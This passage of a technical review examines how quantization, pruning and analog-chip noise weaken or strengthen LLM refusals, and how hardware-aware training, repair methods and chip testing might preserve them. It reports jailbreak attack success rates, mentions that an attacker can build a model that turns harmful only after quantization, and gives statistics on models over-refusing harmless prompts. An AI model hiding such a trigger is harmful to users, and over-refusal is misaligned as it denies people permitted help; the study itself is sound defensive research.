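Broader surveys have found no general loss of refusal at 4 bits. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models from six families at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits, using six other models to judge whether about 322,000 replies were safe. At 4 bits, attack success stayed level or fell in seven of the nine models. The clearest failure was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model at the start, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. The study measured only safety, so it does not show whether refusal fell faster than capability in that model.

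Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, assessed 66 quantized versions of four models on four safety benchmarks. One was a new set of 1,067 questions, for which human annotators labeled the answers. No quantization method was consistently the safest. Some methods that train the model during quantization did worse than others. The ranking compares methods on safety only, so it also doesn't show how quantization's effect on safety compares with its effect on capability.

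Over-refusal also changes in both directions. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), a safety classifier labeled replies to XSTest's 250 safe prompts. Averaged over all the models, refusals of these prompts hardly changed, from 18.6% at full precision to 19.1% at 4 bits. The average concealed significant changes in four models:

| Model | Change in refusals of safe prompts at 4 bits (points) |
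|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +22.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +5.2 |
| SmolLM2-360M | −7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −15.2 |

No 8-bit copy changed significantly. The two Qwen models differ in size by only a billion weights, yet one became much more cautious and the other much less cautious. If the more cautious copy also refused more harmful requests, it would have looked safer than its original in an audit that used only harmful prompts.

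*Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, 2026) gives a different account. According to Kaya's summary, the study covered sixteen models and found that quantization shrinks the margins by which models make decisions, rather than adding random noise to them. Quantization affected some kinds of decision more than others, so whether refusal fell faster than capability would depend on which decisions were compared.

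Shrinkage on its own would not change a model's preferred answer, but it would make the answer easier for any other error to overturn. Let *s* be the factor by which a margin *m* shrinks, and suppose that some remaining random error has a standard deviation of σ. The chance that the decision flips is then

P(flip) = Φ(−s·|m| / σ)

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. A decision with a margin of 2σ flips 2.3% of the time. If rounding shrinks the margin to 60% of its size, it flips 11.5% of the time.

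Finally, an attacker can deliberately build a model that behaves safely at full precision and harmfully after ordinary quantization.

### Damage from fine-tuning

The largest reported losses of safety came from quantization methods that include further training. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared four quantization methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. Three of them fine-tune the model on sample data during or after rounding. The researchers tested each of these three with two separate sets of sample data, one of ten ordinary conversations and one of ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers. AlpacaEval measures how useful a model's replies are in general.

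| Model and method | Attack success, 8-bit, ordinary data | Attack success, 4-bit, ordinary data | Attack success, 4-bit, harmful data | AlpacaEval, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% | 77.4% | 66.4 |
| Llama 2, LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 71.2% | 66.5 |
| Llama 2, QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 85.3% | 63.9 |
| Gemma, AQLM | 23.7% | 25.3% | 55.4% | 61.8 |
| Gemma, LLM-QAT | 18.4% | 20.7% | 52.9% | 62.9 |
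| Gemma, QLoRA | 37.1% | 39.4% | 61.3% | 59.1 |

Before quantization, attack success was 0.3% for Llama 2 and 9.2% for Gemma, and their AlpacaEval scores were 71.4 and 66.5. Quantization reduced safety more than usefulness. For example, LLM-QAT at 4 bits with ordinary data lowered the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 resisted by 17% and its AlpacaEval score by 7%.

Rounding is probably not the main cause, however. In a simple format, the steps between neighboring values are about 18 times smaller at 8 bits than at 4, so if rounding had caused the damage, most of it should have disappeared at 8 bits. But for both models and all three methods, at least 80% of the increase in attack success on ordinary data was already present at 8 bits. The results with harmful data also suggest a different cause, since the training examples changed while the format stayed the same. Even harmless fine-tuning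 can weaken refusal, and that seems to account for most of what Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured.

The fourth method, AWQ, complicates this explanation because it does no fine-tuning. The researchers tested it with a sampling attack, which draws tokens more randomly in the hope that one reply will comply. The attack's success rate on Llama 2 rose from 29.8% at full precision to 39.1% at 8 bits and 42.4% at 4 bits. The large rise at 8 bits is unusual, since Kaya and *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* found no reliable effect there. Something else in the test may have raised the scores of the quantized copies.

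### Refusal in pruned models

Pruning research gave early evidence that refusal can depend on a small share of a model's weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored each weight in Llama 2 chat models by how much it mattered for safe answers and for ordinary ones. About 3% of the weights mattered for safety but little for anything else. Removing them destroyed much of the models' safety but left most of their general ability intact.

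Random damage would rarely be concentrated in these weights. If 3% of all weights failed at random, 97% of the safety weights would be untouched, and the damaged safety weights would make up only about one in 1,100 of the model's weights. The result therefore shows that refusal can fail before capability when someone chooses which weights to remove, but it doesn't show that random errors would have this effect.

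Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) reported the opposite effect in *Pruning for Protection*. They used Wanda, a method that removes weights with a low value of

score = |w| · ‖x‖

where *w* is the weight and ‖x‖ is the overall size of the activations that it multiplies on some sample text. Removing up to about a fifth of the weights made three chat models more resistant to jailbreaks without reducing their scores on standard benchmarks. The models that were safest to begin with benefited most. Part of the gain may be a selection effect, because people had devised the jailbreaks against unpruned models. But the contrast with the work of Wei and colleagues still shows that removing weights does not have one general effect on safety. It depends on which weights go.

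More recently, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) compared pruning, quantization and a third compression method in *UNICOMP*. They conclude that a compressed model's performance does not reliably indicate its safety, fairness or privacy. Their safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of harmful requests and willingness to answer harmless ones. If a pruned model refused fewer requests of every kind, its worse result on harmful requests and better result on harmless ones could partly cancel out in the combined score.

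The capability results show how much harm pruning can do. The table gives results for removing half the weights. The pruning method SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes.

| Model | Measure | Original | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 61.4% | 40.6% | 48.3% |
| | GSM8K | 76.8% | 19.5% | 36.9% |
| | Instruction following (IFBench) | 28.3% | 20.7% | 25.0% |
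| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 71.8% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| | GSM8K | 86.7% | 75.8% | 74.9% |
| | Instruction following (IFBench) | 30.0% | 25.3% | 20.7% |

Pruning with Wanda cut Llama's arithmetic score by three quarters and Qwen's by an eighth. If refusal had declined by a fifth in both models, it would have declined less than arithmetic in Llama but more than arithmetic in Qwen.

### Pruning and programming noise of the same size

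To compare pruning with a chip's errors, suppose that a matrix's weights follow a bell curve. Setting a random share *p* of them to zero removes the same share of their total squared size, so the relative error is √p. Removing the smallest weights instead causes a much smaller error for the same number of zeros.

| Change to the weights | Error (% of the weights' size) |
|---|---|
| Smallest 20% set to zero | 6.5 |
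| Smallest 50% set to zero | 27 |
| Random 3% set to zero | 17 |
| Random 7% set to zero | 26 |
| Programming noise on IBM's chip | 17 to 26 |

Removing the smaller half of the weights therefore changes a matrix about as much as programming noise does. Wanda does not always remove the smallest weights, so its error would be somewhat larger. The losses that von Rad and colleagues measured show that an error of this size can harm one model mildly and another severely.

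The two kinds of error have different patterns, though. On IBM's chip, the error is usually larger than the weight for weights below about 2.8% of the largest. These weights can be thought of as pruned, since their original values are mostly lost in the noise. In the worked example used for programming noise, where the weights have a standard deviation one fifth of the maximum, they make up 11% of the matrix. But setting them all to zero would change the matrix by less than 3% of its size, and they receive only about 2% of the total squared noise. The rest falls on larger weights, which the chip alters but does not remove.

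Memory devices stuck at zero resemble random pruning more closely. If two devices share a weight and one sticks at zero, the weight loses about half its value. With 1% of devices stuck at zero, about 2% of the weights would be halved, an error of 7% of the weights' size. Devices stuck at their highest conductance have no equivalent in pruning. One of them could shift a weight by half the largest weight, or 2.5 times the size of a typical weight in the example.

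### Random noise in place of rounding

Programming noise, unlike rounding error, has no upper limit, but this probably matters little because each output adds up the contributions of thousands of weights. About 2,200 of Phi-3-mini's 3.8 billion weights would be off by more than five standard deviations. In a row of 4,096 weights, a single error of five standard deviations adds only about 0.6% to the expected squared error. The exception would be a model that relies unusually heavily on one weight.

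Whether the errors have a consistent pattern probably matters more. Kaya summarizes a comparison by Razan and Shivam (2026), who looked at the margin by which a model favors opening its reply with a refusal. Real 4-bit rounding flipped more refusals than they predicted by treating the error as random noise, equally strong in all directions. The refusals that flipped were those with the smallest margins in the original model. If this holds more generally, quantization audits would tend to overstate how many refusals an analog error of the same size would flip.

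Capability may not follow the same rule. Gong and colleagues found that artificial errors hurt the general performance of LLaMA models more than rounding errors of equal size did. If both results applied to one model, replacing rounding with random noise would harm refusal less and capability more, which would support the second view. Büchel and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-1B. But this is only a hypothesis, because Gong and colleagues rounded activations as well as weights, and the two comparisons used different measures.

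It is also unclear whether random noise shrinks decision margins. Small, independent errors should raise a margin as often as they lower it, but in the analysis by Feng and colleagues, noise on analog hardware narrowed the correct token's lead. If noise shrinks the margin on nearly every chip, it would weaken refusals on nearly all of them, whereas random shifts in either direction would make some chips more cautious and others less so.

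Different rounding methods also tend to fail on the same inputs. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of various 3-bit and 4-bit methods on ordinary text and found an average correlation of 0.82. This is consistent with Kaya's finding that each rounding error has its own effect, because the correlation concerns how large the errors are on each input, not whether a model becomes more or less willing to comply. Many kinds of error might disturb the same vulnerable request, with the particular error determining which way the answer changes.

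### Errors that depend on sample text

Methods such as GPTQ choose rounded weights that keep a layer's outputs accurate on sample text. They try to minimize

‖(W_rounded − W) · X‖²

where *X* holds the activations that the sample text produces. This can push the error into patterns that the sample text rarely uses. If harmful requests use those patterns, refusal could suffer even when ordinary performance does not.

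For example, suppose a layer has two weights of 0.5, and the format allows only 0.4 and 0.6. On the sample text, both activations are always 1, so the correct output is 1. Rounding one weight down to 0.4 and the other up to 0.6 still gives exactly 1. If a harmful request produces activations of 1 and −1, the output should be 0, but the rounded weights give −0.2.

| Activations | Error after rounding | Typical error from independent noise of 0.1 per weight |
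|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (sample text) | 0 | 0.14 |
| 1 and −1 (harmful request) | −0.2 | 0.14 |

The noise makes the model less accurate on the sample text but affects both inputs alike. Programming noise affects them alike because writing weights to a chip does not involve any sample text.

Kadadekar found some evidence of such a bias in real models. The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts received 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons in the AWQ and GPTQ copies. The ratio was similar whether or not a copy had lost its refusals, so it does not explain which copies failed. The refusal direction does not explain the failures either, because it stayed almost unchanged in every quantized copy.

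Sample text can still affect an analog chip if engineers use it to set the converters' input ranges. Clipping values outside those ranges might then introduce a bias against refusal, even though the weights would carry none.

### Outliers and the choice of scale

Outliers harm both quantized models and analog chips, because the largest value in a group sets the scale for the whole group. Studies of the key-value cache illustrate how this can affect refusal. The cache stores a model's attention activations for earlier tokens so that the model does not have to recompute them. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) rounded the cached values but not the weights, then tested refusal on 320 HarmBench requests.

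| Model | Original | 4-bit cache | 3-bit cache | 2-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% |

Refusal rates barely changed at 4 bits and were much lower at 2 bits in all four models, but DeepSeek-7B had already lost a third of its refusals at 3 bits. The net rates again hide changes in both directions. At 3 bits, Llama-3.1-8B refused more requests overall, yet complied with 12% of the requests it had originally refused. At 2 bits, some of the responses that replaced refusals may be nonsense rather than harmful help.

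*The Channel Geometry of Refusal* traces part of the damage to the scale used for rounding. In one kind of failure, an outlier in one channel, or column of activations, makes the shared scale too coarse for the other channels, and the values carrying refusal are lost. In Mistral-7B, rounding the cache removed 15.2% of refusals while perplexity rose by only 3%. One remedy is to give each channel its own scale, and a diagnostic procedure built on this idea recovered up to 97% of the lost safety behavior.

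The same thing could happen to weights on a chip. If refusal depended on small weights that share a tile with an outlier, it could fail while most of the model stayed accurate. But the evidence concerns activations, and most analog designs keep the cache on digital hardware, so it justifies testing different tile sizes but doesn't show that refusal would fail.

### Sampling and read noise

Raising the sampling temperature makes a model's choice of tokens more random, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time. Read noise on an analog chip can have a similar effect. Prasad and Pal found that a higher temperature made the decisions of vulnerable models much less stable, even where their average attack success changed little. Their measure of this instability reached 53% at the highest temperature. The combined effect of rounding and temperature was mostly smaller than the sum of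 their separate effects.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Between 18% and 28% of prompts produced both refusals and compliance. This does not require any single answer to be very unstable. If a model has a probability *p* of complying with a request each time, the chance that it complies at least once in *n* independent attempts is

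1 − (1 − p)^n

With *p* at 1% and 20 attempts, that is 18%.

The formula also applies to read noise if the noise is independent between attempts. The rates that Larsen and Prasad and Pal measured don't carry over, because sampling adds randomness only when the model picks a token, whereas read noise enters every analog multiplication and partly averages out. Read noise might cause much less instability than a high sampling temperature, or more if it disturbs the early layers.

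### Drift

Conductance drift has no close counterpart in either rounding or pruning because it keeps growing, although part of it, like a rounding error, is the same on every chip of a design. If a weight's drift exponent differs from the average by δ, the relative error that remains after the chip's correction is approximately

−δ · ln(t/t_0)

If *t_0* is one minute, the logarithm is 7.3 after a day and 13.2 after a year, so more than half of the first year's distortion occurs within the first day.

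In Kaya's tests, the shift in compliance grew almost in proportion to the size of a fixed rounding error. If refusal responded the same way to the shared part of drift, a manufacturer could estimate much of the first year's change from measurements on the first day. This prediction extrapolates from rounding error to drift, and it would fail if the distortion moved the model to the edge of a safety basin.

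### Which findings carry over

Llama-3.2-1B allows a direct comparison because researchers have tested it under both quantization and simulated analog noise. In Kadadekar's tests, the refusal rate on harmful requests was 62 percentage points lower for the AWQ copy than for the original, and 68 points lower for the GPTQ copy. Under simulated noise from IBM's chip, the rate rose by 2 points on average. The prompts differed, and the quantized copies may have been broken, but a forecast of the analog result based on those copies would have been badly wrong. Refusals of XSTest's safe prompts changed more similarly, rising by 5.2 points at 4 bits and 3.4 points under analog noise, though a single agreement could easily be chance.

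The size and direction of a quantized model's shift therefore do not transfer to an analog copy, and neither does a ranking of formats. The small changes in Q4_K_M copies are evidence about that rounding scheme, not about 4-bit precision or a chip with noise of a similar size. The results of Wei and colleagues do not transfer to ordinary noise either, because a chip's noise is not targeted at the weights that matter for safety. The absence of significant shifts in most 8-bit copies is not evidence about 8-bit converters, because those copies had rounded weights, whereas a converter rounds activations. Zhang and colleagues found that rounding activations to 8 bits raised attack success to 42% in Llama-3.1-8B.

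The finding that measuring capability is no substitute for measuring refusal does carry over. It holds for many quantized models, and in the analog simulations Llama-3.2-1B lost half its arithmetic score with almost no change in its refusal rate. The finding that different models shift in different directions also carries over, so the average change across models can be close to zero while individual models change a great deal. Any small error should be most likely to change a model's response to requests near its refusal threshold, because this depends on the size of the margin, not the type of hardware.

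Several other results are only suggestive. Refusal stayed steady in most models with a 4-bit cache and fell sharply at 2 bits, which fits the idea of a safety basin but does not show how much analog noise a model can tolerate. Different rounding methods disturb overlapping sets of inputs, which suggests that a developer could use quantized copies to find requests likely to fail on a chip, though nobody appears to have tried this with refusal. The losses that Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured are more relevant to hardware-aware training, which also changes the weights by fine-tuning. They do not predict the losses for a model written to a chip unchanged.

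Quantization results should be most useful for chips that store only a few target values, such as the one from IBM and Micron with sixteen conductances. Before making any chips, a developer could apply the same rounding on a digital processor and test whether the model still refuses harmful requests, though the test would leave out each chip's programming noise.

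## Retraining, repairing and testing a model for an analog chip

Before a model is written to an analog chip, a developer can continue its training with simulated hardware errors so that it learns to tolerate the real ones. This method, called hardware-aware training, appears to be the only remedy with published results on refusal under noise measured on an analog chip. Several other methods protect refusal more directly, but researchers have tested them mainly on quantized models.

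### How hardware-aware training works

Büchel and colleagues retrained the two models they had tested under noise, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B. They had no access to the original training data, so they used text that the models generated themselves. Each model started with only the marker that begins a text and sampled one token at a time from its own probabilities. They collected 20 billion tokens this way, less than 1% of the amount in pretraining. Doubling the number of generated tokens for Llama slightly lowered its average score.

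They then trained a copy of each model to reproduce the original's probabilities on this text, a technique called distillation. In its usual form, distillation minimizes

loss = Σ p(y) · log [p(y) / q(y)]

at every position in the text, where p(y) is the original's probability for a possible next token *y* and q(y) is the copy's. The copy runs with simulated hardware errors, while the original runs without them. Ordinary training would instead teach the copy to imitate the text itself. In a smaller experiment with a billion tokens of web text, Phi-3-mini's average capability score was 8 points lower without distillation.

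The simulated errors include 8-bit rounding of each layer's inputs and outputs, as well as random noise in the weights:

W_noisy = W + γ · W_max · τ

Here W_max is the largest weight in a channel, which is the set of weights that feed one output, and τ is a random number drawn from a standard bell curve, separately for each weight at each pass. The noise level γ was 2% for Phi-3-mini and 3% for Llama. After every training step, the software also clips the weights, moving any that are more than a set number of standard deviations from zero back to that limit. Limits between 2 and 3.5 standard deviations worked best.

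In an experiment with Phi-3-mini, training with clipping raised the average benchmark score under chip noise by 2.5 points, and adding noise during training raised it by only another 0.5. Clipping helps because it removes the outliers that set the scale for the other weights. In the earlier worked example, clipping at three standard deviations would reduce programming noise from about 26% of the weights' overall size to about 19%. The signal-to-noise ratios that Büchel and colleagues report imply a similar improvement, from 25% to 21% for Phi-3-mini and from 26% to 19% for Llama. These comparisons cover capability and error size, and the researchers did not run XSTest on a model trained with clipping alone.

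Retraining Phi-3-mini took 96 graphics processors about 230 hours. Retraining also reduced accuracy somewhat when there was no noise. Llama's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell from 45.8% to 36.3%. Under noise, however, the retrained models scored higher than the originals, with 30.8% compared with 22.6% for Llama and 71.4% compared with 58.5% for Phi-3-mini.

### What retraining did to refusal

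Büchel and colleagues also tested models retrained with LLM-QAT, a method that prepares a model for 4-bit rounding but adds no random noise. The table compares the XSTest results. The figures after ± are standard deviations over ten noisy copies, and the values in the last two columns are calculated from the average rates using the signal detection formulas.

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
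|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original, no noise | 82.0% | 18.4% | 1.82 | −0.01 |
| Phi-3-mini, hardware-aware, no noise | 81.5% | 16.0% | 1.89 | 0.05 |
| Phi-3-mini, hardware-aware, with noise | 80.7% (±2.5) | 16.5% (±3.1) | 1.84 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, original, no noise | 77.0% | 8.0% | 2.14 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, hardware-aware, no noise | 88.5% | 16.4% | 2.18 | −0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, hardware-aware, with noise | 87.5% (±2.4) | 16.7% (±4.3) | 2.12 | −0.09 |
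| Llama-3.2-1B, LLM-QAT, no noise | 94.5% | 29.6% | 2.13 | −0.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, LLM-QAT, with noise | 92.6% (±2.1) | 30.7% (±5.7) | 1.95 | −0.47 |

The retraining worked well for Phi-3-mini. Noise reduced the original model's refusal rate on harmful prompts by 8.7 points, but it reduced the retrained model's by less than one. The retrained model also refused harmless prompts at close to the original rate.

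The noisy copies also became more alike in how often they refused harmful prompts. The standard deviation of their refusal rates fell from 6.7 to 2.5 points in Phi-3-mini and from 8.7 to 2.4 in Llama. Independent changes in the results of 200 prompts could produce all of the remaining variation, so the retrained copies may have almost no lasting differences in these rates. If the rates follow a bell curve, about 60% of noisy copies of the original Phi-3-mini would refuse fewer than 75% of the harmful prompts, compared with about 1% of the retrained copies. Llama's copies still differed as much as before in how often they refused harmless prompts.

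Retraining also made Llama refuse about twice as many harmless prompts. Almost all of this increase came from the training, since the refusal rate was already 16.4% before the researchers added noise. The model's ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones hardly changed, but its threshold for refusing fell, so it refused more of both. LLM-QAT lowered the threshold much further. A tester who used only harmful prompts would have ranked the LLM-QAT model as the safest Llama, although it refused almost a third of the harmless prompts.

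It is unclear why Llama's threshold moved. Phi-3-mini's barely moved, even with LLM-QAT, and each result comes from a single training run. Llama's may have moved because text generated from an empty start contains few harmful requests or harmless look-alikes, so distillation had few examples of which requests the original model refuses and which it answers. If so, a developer could add both kinds of prompt to the training text and distill the original model's answers to them. A less strict system prompt might also correct part of the shift, because system prompts affect thresholds more than discrimination.

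A model that tolerates programming noise may perform poorly under conductance drift. The LLM-QAT version of Phi-3-mini withstood programming noise fairly well on XSTest, but when Büchel and colleagues simulated a year of drift, it scored only 49.4% on the ARC-C science questions, compared with 58.9% for the original model and 68.6% for the hardware-aware version.

### Strengthening refusal before programming

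Hardware-aware training tries to preserve everything a model does. A developer could also train refusal itself to withstand changes in the weights.

Liu and colleagues do this with zeroth-order optimization, which estimates how to improve a model from its loss at randomly perturbed weights. One step calculates

g = v · [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / 2β

where θ stands for the weights, *v* is random noise, β sets its strength and *f* is the loss for safety training. If the loss is higher at θ + βv than at θ − βv, the step moves the weights away from *v*. Ordinary training uses the slope of the loss at the model's exact weights, whereas this method measures the loss only at nearby points. It therefore favors weights whose neighbors are also safe.

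Because the method learns slowly, Liu and colleagues used it only after 100 steps of ordinary safety training. They also restricted it to the most sensitive layers, which they found by perturbing or rounding one layer at a time and measuring how much the safety loss rose. For Llama-3-8B under their strongest weight noise, the results were:

| Version | Benchmark accuracy | Attack success, HarmBench classifier | Attack success, Llama Guard | Attack success, refusal phrases |
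|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| After ordinary safety training | 60.2% | 12.0% | 10.7% | 14.7% |
| After zeroth-order steps as well | 61.4% | 10.7% | 9.7% | 15.6% |

Ordinary safety training accounts for most of the improvement. The zeroth-order steps lowered two of the attack success rates by about one point and raised the third by about the same amount. With a few hundred prompts, these changes could easily be chance. When the researchers applied the steps to all layers instead of selected ones, attack success under this noise did not change. The steps helped more against 4-bit rounding of the weights, where the all-layer version lowered attack success by 2 to 5 points.

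All three safety scores come from harmful requests, so the extra training may partly have made the model refuse more requests of every kind. The zeroth-order stage took only about two and a half minutes, compared with 19 minutes for the ordinary safety training. To adapt the method to an analog chip, a developer could draw *v* from the chip's noise formula instead of giving every weight the same amount of noise.

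Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, propose a related approach based on the idea of a safety basin. They train a model to perform well under Gaussian changes to its weights, which should widen the basin around it, and report that the model then forgets less during later fine-tuning. They also use the basin's width to derive a limit on the harm any fine-tuning can do, but this limit applies to a specially constructed smoothed model rather than an ordinary one.

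This training resembles the noise step in hardware-aware training, so the two would be easy to combine. The experiments by Chen, Wei and colleagues also show why a developer should test a model again after any retraining. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on a common instruction dataset moved its weights in a direction where the basin was narrower than in random directions. Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples destroyed its refusals but left its other benchmark scores intact.

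Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, instead build safety into quantization itself. To the usual aim of staying close to the full-precision model's outputs, they add a term that pushes the quantized model away from the pretrained base model, which has had no safety training:

loss = KL(p_chat, q) − α · KL(p_base, q)

KL measures how far apart two sets of token probabilities are, using the same formula as the distillation loss. Here *q* is the quantized model, and p_chat and p_base are the safety-trained and base models. The first term covers the 500 tokens to which the safety-trained model assigns the highest probability, and the second covers the 500 on which the two full-precision models differ most. This selection keeps training stable; without it, and with α at 1, perplexity rose above 69,000.

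Wee and colleagues' method, with both weights and activations at 4 bits, gave Llama-3.1-8B a score of 60.1% on SafetyBench, compared with 57.5% for the best competing method and 62.6% before quantization. On Qwen2-7B, it beat the best competitor by only 0.3 points. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, so it mostly measures what a model knows rather than whether it refuses harmful requests. However, Wee and colleagues also reported that their method made Qwen2-7B more resistant to harmful requests than the other methods they compared.

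The method would need changes before it could help on a chip. It adjusts how software scales and rotates each matrix before rounding, and leaves the model's trained weights unchanged. With SpinQuant, which also rotates matrices before rounding, Phi-3-mini's average benchmark score fell from 67.6% to 43.7% when Büchel and colleagues added chip noise. The unmodified model scored 62.0% under the same noise. It would be safer to drop the rotations and add the loss term that pushes the model away from its base version to the loss used in hardware-aware training.

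### Repairing a model that has lost refusals

Another option is to find out how a particular copy has changed and then correct it. The patching method in *Q-resafe* by Chen, Zhang and colleagues gives the same prompts to the original model and to a quantized copy. It treats the original's answer as the better one in each pair and trains the copy to minimize

loss = −log S( β·log [π(y_w) / π_0(y_w)] − β·log [π(y_l) / π_0(y_l)] )

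where y_w is the original's answer, y_l is the damaged copy's answer, π is the copy during repair and π_0 is the copy before it. The function S turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the original's answer becomes more likely and the damaged copy's answer becomes less likely.

The repair changes only the weights that matter most for safety, which the researchers identify by multiplying each weight by the slope of the loss with respect to it. By default, they update the top 60%. For 4-bit Llama 2 with ordinary conversations as training data, attack success was 1.8%, compared with 16.9% to 42.3% for three quantization methods that include fine-tuning. Updating only the top 20% left attack success at 13.9%. Attack success was almost the same, at 1.5% and 2.4%, in two further comparisons where the researchers used the same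 answer pairs but updated all the weights by standard preference training. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from the answer pairs, while selecting weights mainly saves time.

This repair is harder on an analog chip because programming the corrected weights would replace the old random errors with new ones, which the repair was not fitted to. Software, by contrast, can save a repaired 4-bit model exactly. A developer could instead collect bad answers from many simulated noisy copies and train one model to avoid them all, but this would prepare the model before programming rather than repair a single chip.

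When quantizing models without fine-tuning, Chen, Zhang and colleagues kept the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounded only the rest. In one of their sampling attacks on Llama 2, this reduced the attack success rate against the 4-bit copy from 37.1% to 30.6%, close to the 29.8% for the original model. An analog version of this method would keep the safety-critical weights on digital hardware. But if it had to keep 60% of the weights there, the default share in their method, most of the model would no longer benefit from the analog chip.

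Small digital adapters would take up much less space. An adapter is a pair of narrow matrices that runs beside a large one:

y = W_chip · x + B · (A · x)

The chip keeps its large matrix W_chip fixed, and a digital circuit calculates the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter with four directions has 32,768 weights, or 0.2% as many as the matrix. After drift, for example, a manufacturer could update the adapter without reprogramming the chip. Büchel and colleagues suggest using adapters to reduce the resources needed for hardware-aware training, but they did not test the idea.

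An adapter could also hold the safety training, since *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* taught refusal with similarly small updates. Programming noise would not alter an adapter stored on digital hardware. But the adapter would still receive activations from noisy analog layers, so it could not fully protect the model's ability to recognize a harmful request. Training a separate adapter for every chip would also take a lot of processor time. If each one took 1.2 processor-hours, as a repair did for Chen, Zhang and colleagues, a million chips would take 1.2 million processor-hours.

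Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, repair a model without changing its weights through further training. They designed the method for models that lose their refusals during fine-tuning. For each layer of the original safety-trained model, they fit a simple formula,

score = w · h + b

that separates the layer's activations *h* on harmful requests from those on harmless ones. They then quantize the damaged model and choose the scaling and clipping settings with two aims. Activations on harmless requests should stay as they are, and activations on harmful requests should move back to the harmful side of the dividing line.

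On Llama 2 models fine-tuned with up to 20% harmful examples, the repair lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 37.3% to 7.6%. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than one point. The repair took 1.4 hours on one graphics processor. Tan and colleagues repaired damage from fine-tuning, not from rounding or noise, and their main tests did not include harmless prompts that sound harmful. Such prompts produce activations similar to those of harmful ones, so the repair might make a model wrongly refuse them more often.

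The approach could suit analog hardware because many chips already have digital scale factors and offsets for each output. A manufacturer could in principle tune these on a finished chip to restore the separation between harmful and harmless requests, without rewriting any memory devices. Tuning them cannot correct individual weights, so it may not be enough.

### A test for refusal on analog chips

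None of these methods removes the need to test refusal on real chips. A good test would run the same prompts on at least three setups: the original model on digital hardware, the retrained model on digital hardware, and the retrained model on each chip. Without the retrained model's results on digital hardware, a tester could blame the chip for changes that retraining caused, such as Llama's increased over-refusal.

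The prompts should include plainly harmful requests, harmless look-alikes and jailbreaks. Some of the jailbreaks should be developed against the chips themselves, because old ones tend to make a changed model look safer than it is. A test of mathematics or another skill that requires written answers would show whether capability also fell. Judges should label unintelligible replies separately instead of counting them as refusals or harmful help, and people should check a sample of the labels. Testing an 8-bit digital copy of the model would show how many individual answers change under an almost harmless error.

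Testers need to repeat prompts because read noise varies between attempts. If a chip complies with a request on 1% of attempts, a tester needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it comply at least once. Repeating every prompt that often would be slow, so testers could concentrate on requests that the original model only narrowly refuses.

The test should also continue as the chips age. Drift slows over time, so measurements after an hour, a day, a month and a year would be separated by roughly equal amounts of drift. At each point, testers should run the prompts before and after the chip recalibrates to see how much the correction helps. A manufacturer can't wait a year before selling a chip, but it could start running a reference group of chips earlier and watch for changes before they appear in customers' devices.

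### How many chips to test

Suppose a manufacturer wants to know whether its chips refuse fewer harmful requests on average than the original model. If refusal rates differ between chips with a standard deviation of *s*, the number of chips needed to detect an average fall of δ is about

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) · s / δ]²

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. Their sum is 2.8. For the unmodified Phi-3-mini, *s* was 6.7 points in simulation, so detecting a fall of 3 points would take (2.8 × 6.7 / 3)², or about 39 chips. Estimating *s* from the same chips adds about two more.

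| Standard deviation between chips | Example | Chips to detect a 3-point fall | Chips to detect a 5-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | Retrained Phi-3-mini | 8 | 5 |
| 6.7 points | Original Phi-3-mini | 41 | 17 |
| 8.7 points | Original Llama-3.2-1B | 68 | 26 |

Retraining thus makes a model easier to test as well as more robust. Adding prompts would help much less. Even with unlimited prompts, the standard deviation for the original Phi-3-mini would be about 6 points, and the test would need about 33 chips.

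By the same calculation, a test of ten simulated copies of the original Llama could reliably detect only average changes of about 9 points or more, so the small measured rise in its refusal rate is weak evidence that noise leaves its refusals intact.

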